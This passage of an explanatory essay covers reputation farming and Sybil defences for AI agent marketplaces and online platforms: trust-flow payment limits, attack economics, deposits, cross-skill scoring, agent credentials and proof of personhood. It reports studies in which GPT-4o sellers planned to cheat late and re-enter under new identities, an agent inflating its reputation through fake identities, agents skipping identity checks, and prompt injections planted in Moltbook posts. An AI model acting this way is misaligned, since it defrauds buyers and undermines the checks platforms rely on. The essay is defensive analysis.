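Circle has a commercial interest in the results, because most x402 payments use its currency and the company gains if agents make more of them. The paper is also too dismissive of ERC-8004, an alternative. It says ERC-8004 has fewer than 4,000 ratings, but the paper it cites, by Xiong and colleagues, counts more than 155,000 on three blockchains. The payments are on public ledgers, so others can check the main results.

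### AgentValve's limit on losses

AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues at Purdue University, Google and Mysten Labs described in October 2026, blocks a payment unless there is enough trust between the two parties to cover the amount. Anduin ranks providers, which AgentValve does not do, but it does not limit how much a buyer pays the top-ranked one.

Both systems develop an idea from Bazaar, a 2011 design for online marketplaces that used maximum flow to decide whether a single purchase was too risky. In AgentValve, each participant extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to certain others. A payment needs a path, or several paths together, with enough unused trust to cover it. The system reserves that trust until the buyer reports on the result:

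| Buyer's report | Reserved trust | Direct trust in the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Becomes available again | Rises by the amount paid |
| Neutral, or none before the deadline | Becomes available again | No change |
| Negative | Permanently lost | No change |

If honest participants have extended trust to an attacker's accounts through only two links, worth $10 each, they can have at most $20 at risk with all of those accounts combined at any one time. The attacker can't raise this limit by creating thousands of accounts that declare $1,000 of trust in each other, because every payment from an honest buyer still has to cross one of the two links. In simulations with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within this kind of limit.

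The reservation prevents several buyers from relying on the same $10 of trust at the same moment. But it also means that a malicious buyer could pay honest sellers and then complain about them, destroying the trust along the path. AgentValve limits the number of links in a path, so that each dollar paid can destroy only a few dollars of trust between honest participants. With a maximum of four links, for example, each dollar could destroy at most three dollars of trust. To gain trust that leads into the honest part of the network, a malicious buyer must pay an honest seller and then give a positive report.

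Whoever sets up AgentValve chooses a group of trusted accounts, called TrustRoots. To gain initial trust, a new provider can pay a non-refundable fee and receive the same amount of trust from one of these accounts, as long as that account's budget allows it. An attacker can do this too, but must pay $100 for every $100 of trust. Friedman and Resnick considered a similar entry fee, but AgentValve lets providers choose how much to pay. The guarantee depends on the TrustRoots being honest.

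The limit on losses also grows with good behaviour. An attacker who does $500 of satisfactory work for honest buyers gains up to $500 of trust and can then cheat them for that amount. This is still better than a public score, where any number of strangers might pay the attacker because of the same record. The limit holds only if buyers notice that they have been cheated and complain before the deadline. Otherwise, the trust becomes available again and the attacker can reuse it.

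Cost is an obstacle for small purchases. Approving a common payment on Ethereum would cost between $0.04 and $0.21 at the prices in the paper, which is 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment. A cheaper blockchain would lower the cost. So far AgentValve is a prototype that has run on a local copy of Ethereum's software, so it has no record with real buyers.

### Whether karma could work the same way

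A version of Anduin based on Reddit upvotes would not work well, because votes are free. It could start from the authors a reader has upvoted. Other users who upvoted those authors would take the place of fellow customers, and anyone else they upvoted would be a candidate. In the earlier example, the fake customer's $2 payment kept the rating low, but a fake Reddit account could upvote every author the reader likes, and then the attacker, without spending anything.

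The links used to compute a reader's ratings could run from the reader to an author the reader has upvoted, and then to accounts the author has upvoted, rather than to accounts that have upvoted the author. This would help because a fake account can upvote a respected author at any time but cannot make the author upvote it. Accounts that only upvote each other would then have no influence on the reader's ratings. SumUp uses trust links in a similar way to limit fake votes.

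Such a system would stop vote rings, but not accounts that earn karma through genuine votes. Real readers upvoted the Zurich accounts' invented experiences and the cat pictures posted by the accounts that promoted UI Bakery. Some of those readers may have been respected authors, whose votes would be genuine links from the trusted part of the network to an account farmer. Payments have the same weakness, but a buyer has at least spent money on the service.

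A rating that differs from reader to reader can't be used to decide who may post in a subreddit, since that decision has to be the same for everyone. A forum could instead compute ratings from its moderators' viewpoint. This would resemble the vouching lists that some GitHub projects use, except that trust would pass through several people. The moderators would have to vote often and carefully enough for their votes to be informative.

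Platforms could also make users spend reputation points to vote. Stack Overflow already takes one point from users who vote an answer down, according to Prost. If each upvote moved a point from the voter to the author, a ring of fake accounts could pass its points around without creating more. But new accounts would need some starting points, so an attacker could collect points by opening accounts. Honest readers would also lose points by voting, and many would probably stop.

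In MagMell, a publishing system Prost proposes, reviewers can lose some of their reputation if their assessment of a paper turns out to be wrong. In Prost's simulations, the system could rarely settle whether criticism was justified, because the necessary evidence was seldom available. Judging votes on Reddit this way would be harder still, since later events seldom show whether a comment deserved its upvotes.

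## Oversight that relies on reputation, and proposals to tie agents to people

Checking everything every account does takes a lot of work, so platforms usually check trusted accounts less. On Wikipedia and GitHub, for example, established contributors can make some changes without waiting for review. Between AI agents, the whole decision about whether to trust another party can be automatic. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that looks up a stranger's agent in a shared reputation pool and does business with it if the record looks good.

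A good record is useful evidence about people who did not build it for show, but much weaker evidence about an account farmer, who knows the threshold and can behave well until the account has passed it. Reid's group similarly argues that one successful test shows an unfamiliar agent can do something, but no practical number of tests can rule out behaviour that its principal has a reason to hide until later.

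### When it pays to behave well and then cheat

Suppose an account needs *n* contributions to reach a trust threshold, and each costs its principal *c*. The principal then uses the new power for one harmful act, such as planting a backdoor like the one in XZ Utils. The act is worth *G* if it succeeds, and the defenders stop it with probability *q*. On average, the strategy pays when

$$(1-q)\,G > n \cdot c$$

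To deter a principal who pays $1 for each of 20 contributions and stands to gain $10,000, the defenders have to stop more than 99.8 per cent of attempts. If they stop 99 per cent, each $20 attempt still brings in $100 on average. In the table, the outlay stays at $20 and the gain varies.

| Gain from abusing the trust | Chance of being stopped at which the attack only breaks even |
|---|---|
| $20 | 0% |
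| $40 | 50% |
| $100 | 80% |
| $1,000 | 98% |
| $10,000 | 99.8% |

Raising the threshold is a poor remedy. If the defenders stop half of all attempts, they would need to require 5,000 contributions to make a $10,000 attack unprofitable, and honest newcomers would have to meet the same requirement.

Limiting what a reputation score allows someone to do works better because it doesn't depend on catching anyone. A software project could let trusted contributors edit the documentation freely but require a second person to approve anything that goes into a release. A marketplace could cap what its agents pay a seller whose record consists of small jobs.

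The cap has to apply to the combined losses of all victims. If 100 buyers consult the same public rating and each risks $100, a cheat could use that rating to take up to $10,000. AgentValve avoids this problem by reserving trust during each purchase. For some powers, nobody can set a sensible cap. The right to publish new versions of a widely used program could be worth millions to an attacker, so a score alone should never grant it.

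### Penalties, deposits and the value of a kept reputation

The condition leaves out legal penalties. If a principal who is stopped also has to pay a penalty *L*, the attack stops paying once

$$q > \frac{G - n \cdot c}{G + L}$$

With a penalty of $90,000, the defenders in the example need to stop only about 10 per cent of attempts. The penalty works only if somebody can find the principal and make them pay, which is seldom possible when an account can be traced only to an email address.

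It also leaves out the value of keeping the reputation. Once the account has reached the threshold, the principal cannot recover the $20, and the choice is between cheating now and continuing to earn honestly. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice for an AI agent that sells services. The agent's business grows with its rating and the length of its record. In each period, the agent can earn a fee *f* on every dollar of business, or take a share *θ* of the money it handles and start again with a poor reputation. A dollar earned one period later is worth *β* dollars now.

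A better reputation makes honesty more valuable, but it also gives the agent more money to steal. If reputations change slowly and the agent has put down no deposit, the second effect is stronger when

$$\theta > \frac{f}{1-\beta}$$

The right-hand side is the present value of earning the fee forever. In the paper's numerical example, the fee is 6 per cent and a cheat can take 70 per cent. If *β* is 0.90, the fees are worth 60 cents per dollar of business, less than the 70 cents from cheating, so cheating becomes more tempting as reputation grows. If *β* is 0.95, they are worth $1.20, so a better reputation strengthens the reason to stay honest. The condition shows only whether temptation rises or falls with reputation, and a small agent may have no reason to cheat even where it rises.

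This is a problem for oversight that relaxes as a record lengthens, because the checks may be weakest when the temptation is greatest. It is most serious with principals who care little about future income, such as those who plan to leave the market.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would find such strategies without being told to cheat. GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers in a simulated market. Sellers knew the true quality of their goods, while buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings. Sellers earned $4 for honestly selling a good product and $6 for passing off a bad one as good.

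When questioned before they acted, all the sellers showed an intention to cheat near the end of the simulation, and 63 per cent to return under a new identity. Real marketplaces have no final round, but sellers can choose when to leave. Lei's group cites a study of eBay in which sellers received 44 per cent more negative feedback before they left the site.

In a second version of the market, sellers could back their claims with a deposit, set at $8 for a product advertised as good. A buyer could challenge a claim for $1 and collect the deposit if it was false. Counterfeit sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, even though total sales rose from 357 to 462. At these prices, sellers earn more by being honest if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. That is far easier to achieve than 99.8 per cent, because the deposit is larger than the profit from any one lie.

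The size of the effect is uncertain because each average comes from only five runs. In further runs, sellers could talk to each other and faced financial pressure, and counterfeit sales averaged fewer than ten even without deposits. When the pressure came from a price war, deposits made little difference (8.0 against 9.8). The simulated buyers also learned the true quality of every product after buying it, but real buyers of advice or software often do not.

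Deposits have a cost for honest agents too, because the money could be earning a return elsewhere. Gatta and colleagues found that if this cost is high, a larger deposit can increase the busiest agents' incentive to cheat. In their model, however, a larger deposit never causes an agent to cheat if it would otherwise have stayed honest.

### When useful work is a fair price for trust

A reasonable argument for worrying less about reputation farming is that the platform benefits when an agent has to do useful work to earn trust, whatever the principal's motives. Most farmers may want only to look credible to customers, as Kai Gritun's principal apparently did. Suppose each of a farmer's 20 contributions is worth $50 to a project, and one farmer in 100 later does $10,000 of damage. The project then gains $1,000 per farmer and loses $100 on average.

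The balance changes if a larger share of farmers go on to attack, or if a successful attack does far more damage. The benefits and the harm may also fall on different people, since a project's maintainers get the free improvements while a backdoor mostly hurts the program's users.

A more ambitious version of the argument is that platforms should judge the work and ignore who did it, as AutoGPT does with its automated checks. Honest newcomers would then face the same test as everyone else. This approach suits small code changes and tasks whose results a program can check.

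Checking the work itself suits other tasks less well. Automated tests can miss a deliberate backdoor. On r/ChangeMyView, careful reading could not have shown whether a commenter worked in a domestic violence shelter. Some trusted users can also act before anyone can check, for example by deleting posts or spending money.

Cost also limits human review. At the earlier illustrative prices, a platform that has a person spend a minute on every comment would pay 50 times as much to check a comment as the farmer pays to write one. Most large platforms will therefore keep using some record of the author to decide what to check, and they will have to determine which parts of that record are relevant.

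### Whether trust in one skill should count in another

The accounts that promoted UI Bakery earned karma with cat pictures and used it to recommend business software. Separate scores for each kind of work would have made this harder. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) studied whether such scores help in choosing between AI agents, and whether a record in one skill should count towards another.

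They used published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in apps for things like payments, music and phone calls. Software checks each result, so nobody can submit a fake rating. Different agents were best at different apps. Always using the agent with the best overall record gave an average score of 0.743 out of 1, while using the best agent for each app gave 0.784. On a harder set of tasks, choosing by app raised the score by only 0.010.

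Separate scores have a drawback, which is that an agent may have done very few tasks of each kind. A rating system can fill the gap with results from related skills. Say an agent has done *n*ₜ tasks in the skill that a buyer needs, with an average score of *s*ₜ, and *n*ᵣ tasks in a related skill, with an average of *s*ᵣ. Its estimated ability is

$$\frac{n_t s_t + \beta\, n_r s_r}{n_t + \beta\, n_r}$$

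Here *β* is the weight of a result in the related skill, and is unrelated to the *β* in Gatta's model. In simulations, this borrowing helped most when agents differed widely, had few direct results, and tended to be either good at both skills or bad at both. With one result per skill, it reduced the average loss due to picking the wrong agent from 0.176 to 0.107.

Borrowing also lets an attacker use trust earned on an easy skill to get tasks that require a hard one. Xia and Wang added an agent with a perfect record in simple note-taking and no record in phone tasks. Since *n*ₜ is zero, *β* and *n*ᵣ cancel out, and the agent's estimated ability at phone tasks equals its note-taking score of 1, even if it has done only one note-taking task. The system then gave the phone tasks to this agent, which could not do them, and the loss compared with the best available agent rose from 0 to 0.94.

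Reducing the weight or limiting how many note-taking results count does not help, because the quantities cancel. Borrowing only between skills that really go together does not help either, because the honest agents' scores in these two skills had a correlation of 0.86.

The defence that worked was to ignore related skills until an agent had at least one direct result, which brought the loss back to 0. An attacker can get past this rule by failing one phone task and then completing 64 note-taking tasks, which raises the estimate to 0.86 when *β* is 0.1. Xia and Wang call this a steep price and point out that an attacker with two or more failures did not succeed within 64 tasks. But an attacker has no reason to fail twice, and at $1 a task, the 65 tasks cost $65.

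The study concerns agents that lack a skill rather than agents whose principals mean harm. An agent that handles phone tasks well until somebody relies on it would pass any rule of this kind. Separate scores still make reputation harder to farm, because the attacker has to do the work that the buyer cares about. A software project could apply the same idea by giving little weight to a contributor's merged changes elsewhere when deciding who gets commit access.

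### Tying agents to a principal

Separate scores also don't help if the attacker writes the reviews. In an example from Reid's framework, an agent discovers that it can raise its reputation through a Sybil attack. The fake praise hides any genuine warning, and a second agent mistakes the first for a widely used service with many satisfied customers and does business with it.

The framework's first remedy is to give each person at most one root credential, a basic proof of identity that all of that person's agents depend on. The second is to let other agents see when several identities belong to the same person. The reputation system could then disregard endorsements that all lead back to one person. The remedies would also have excluded the many unclaimed agents on Moltbook, which had about 88 registered agents for every known owner.

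A third control is to search for clusters of identities with similar behaviour or registration details, much as online shops search for fake reviews. It does not need the principal's cooperation, but a careful principal can evade it.

Some proposals also limit what an agent may do in its principal's name. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), the owner signs a digital credential that gives an agent certain powers for a set time. In one example, an agent may trade up to $50,000 between two dates, after which its permission expires automatically. Such a limit caps the gain from abuse without relying on a reputation score.

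*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry that refuses any agent without a clear owner. An agent that lost contact with its principal would lose its authority when its credential expired or it failed to check in, and every service covered by the scheme would then turn it away. This would bring back the threat of legal penalties, since every registered agent would have an owner who could be sued.

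Chains of agents are harder to handle. If a person's agent hires a second agent, which hires a third, each hired agent should receive no more authority than the agent that hired it. *AI Identity* (2026) identifies the central gap in accountability as the lack of a deployed standard for checking such chains.

No organisation issues credentials that most agents would recognise. Reid and colleagues compare the situation with secure websites, which became nearly universal after Let's Encrypt began issuing the necessary certificates automatically and free of charge. A company can issue credentials to agents on its own platform, but people who run OpenClaw on their own computers have no such issuer. Credentials are also difficult to withdraw when no central service can notify everyone who might rely on them. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this problem but are awkward for agents that run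 for months.

Agents may not require credentials even where they exist. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which agents occasionally agreed to skip the identity check altogether. Ordinary software should therefore enforce the check, so that no one can persuade an agent to skip it.

An agent's visible principal may not be the person controlling it. A thief who used one of Moltbook's exposed login tokens would have benefited from another agent's record without contributing anything to it. Attackers can also hide instructions in posts that agents read. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, cites an assessment that found 506 such attempts in the site's first 72 hours, and adds that a single actor was behind most of the activity researchers observed. If principals had to answer for everything their agents did, some would be held responsible for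 a stranger's attack, although they would also have a reason to secure their agents better.

### Proof of personhood

Limiting each person to one root credential does little if people can easily get a second one. Reid's group notes that existing checks often use state-issued documents, phone numbers or payment cards. Phone numbers are a weak basis for these checks in countries where vendors sell phone verifications cheaply.

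Adler, Hitzig and co-authors from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities analysed a different approach in *Personhood credentials* (2024). Co-author Tobin South told MIT News' *3 Questions* that such credentials let you "prove you are human without revealing anything else about your identity". An issuer first checks that the applicant is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials. When the holder later joins a website, their device sends a cryptographic proof that they have a valid credential. The site can recognise when the same credential is used to join again, but does not learn who the holder is. This is close to Friedman and Resnick's 2001 proposal to give each person a single irreplaceable pseudonym per community.

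Issuers can check for duplicates in several ways. Prost mentions "pseudonym parties", where people collect their credentials in person. If all the parties take place at the same time, nobody can attend two, which removes the weakness that Douceur found in tests held one after another. World, whose World ID Reddit accepts in its human checks, scans people's irises instead. Singal (2026) reported in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World launched tools for banks in October 2026 that combine its credentials with a check that a live person is present. The launch also included verification for AI agents. Hale (2026), in *Zoom can now tell you for sure that the person you're speaking*, covered a version that helps Zoom users check that they are not talking to a deepfake.

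Privacy is the most obvious objection. Cryptography can hide the holder's identity from websites, but the issuer still has to examine the person's body or a document at enrolment, and a leaked iris scan cannot be replaced. Protecting privacy also conflicts with making principals visible. If a person has a different pseudonym on every site, nobody can connect their accounts across sites, so a ring of fake reviewers could operate on several sites without being fully visible on any of them. A shared registry of agents would need one pseudonym per person across the registry, which would reveal more about how each person uses agents. The same anonymity weakens legal penalties, because a site that bans a pseudonym still does not know whom to sue.

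A single method of enrolment would exclude some people, such as those without identity documents or those unwilling to have their eyes scanned. It would also give the issuer great power to refuse or cancel credentials for people it disliked, or to secretly create credentials for people who do not exist. Having several independent issuers eases both problems, since someone rejected by one issuer can go to another, but it weakens the limit on accounts per person. If a site accepts five issuers, one person may be able to open five accounts, which is still far fewer than the thousands they might open without any limit.

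People can also lend or sell their credentials. The usual reply is that each person has only one to sell and may permanently lose access to a site if the buyer misuses it, so a credential should sell for much more than an ordinary account. If people rented out their credentials for $20 each, an account farmer would pay $20,000 to open 1,000 accounts. Sellers ask nine cents for a new Reddit account, or $90 for 1,000.

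However, an extra $20 hardly deters a single valuable attack. In the example with a $10,000 gain, it doubles the attacker's cost to $40, and defenders still have to stop more than 99.6 per cent of attempts to make the attack unprofitable. Proof of personhood is therefore a much better defence against vote rings and mass promotion than against a patient attacker who needs only one trusted account.

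Verifying that a person holds an account also does not keep AI agents off a platform. A verified person can hand the account to an agent right after passing the check, and the credential remains valid. The Zurich researchers could have obtained a separate credential for each account by recruiting 34 willing people, and the invented life stories would have read the same. A site could require a new face scan before every sensitive action, so that someone had to be present, but that person could still approve whatever the agent had prepared without reading it.
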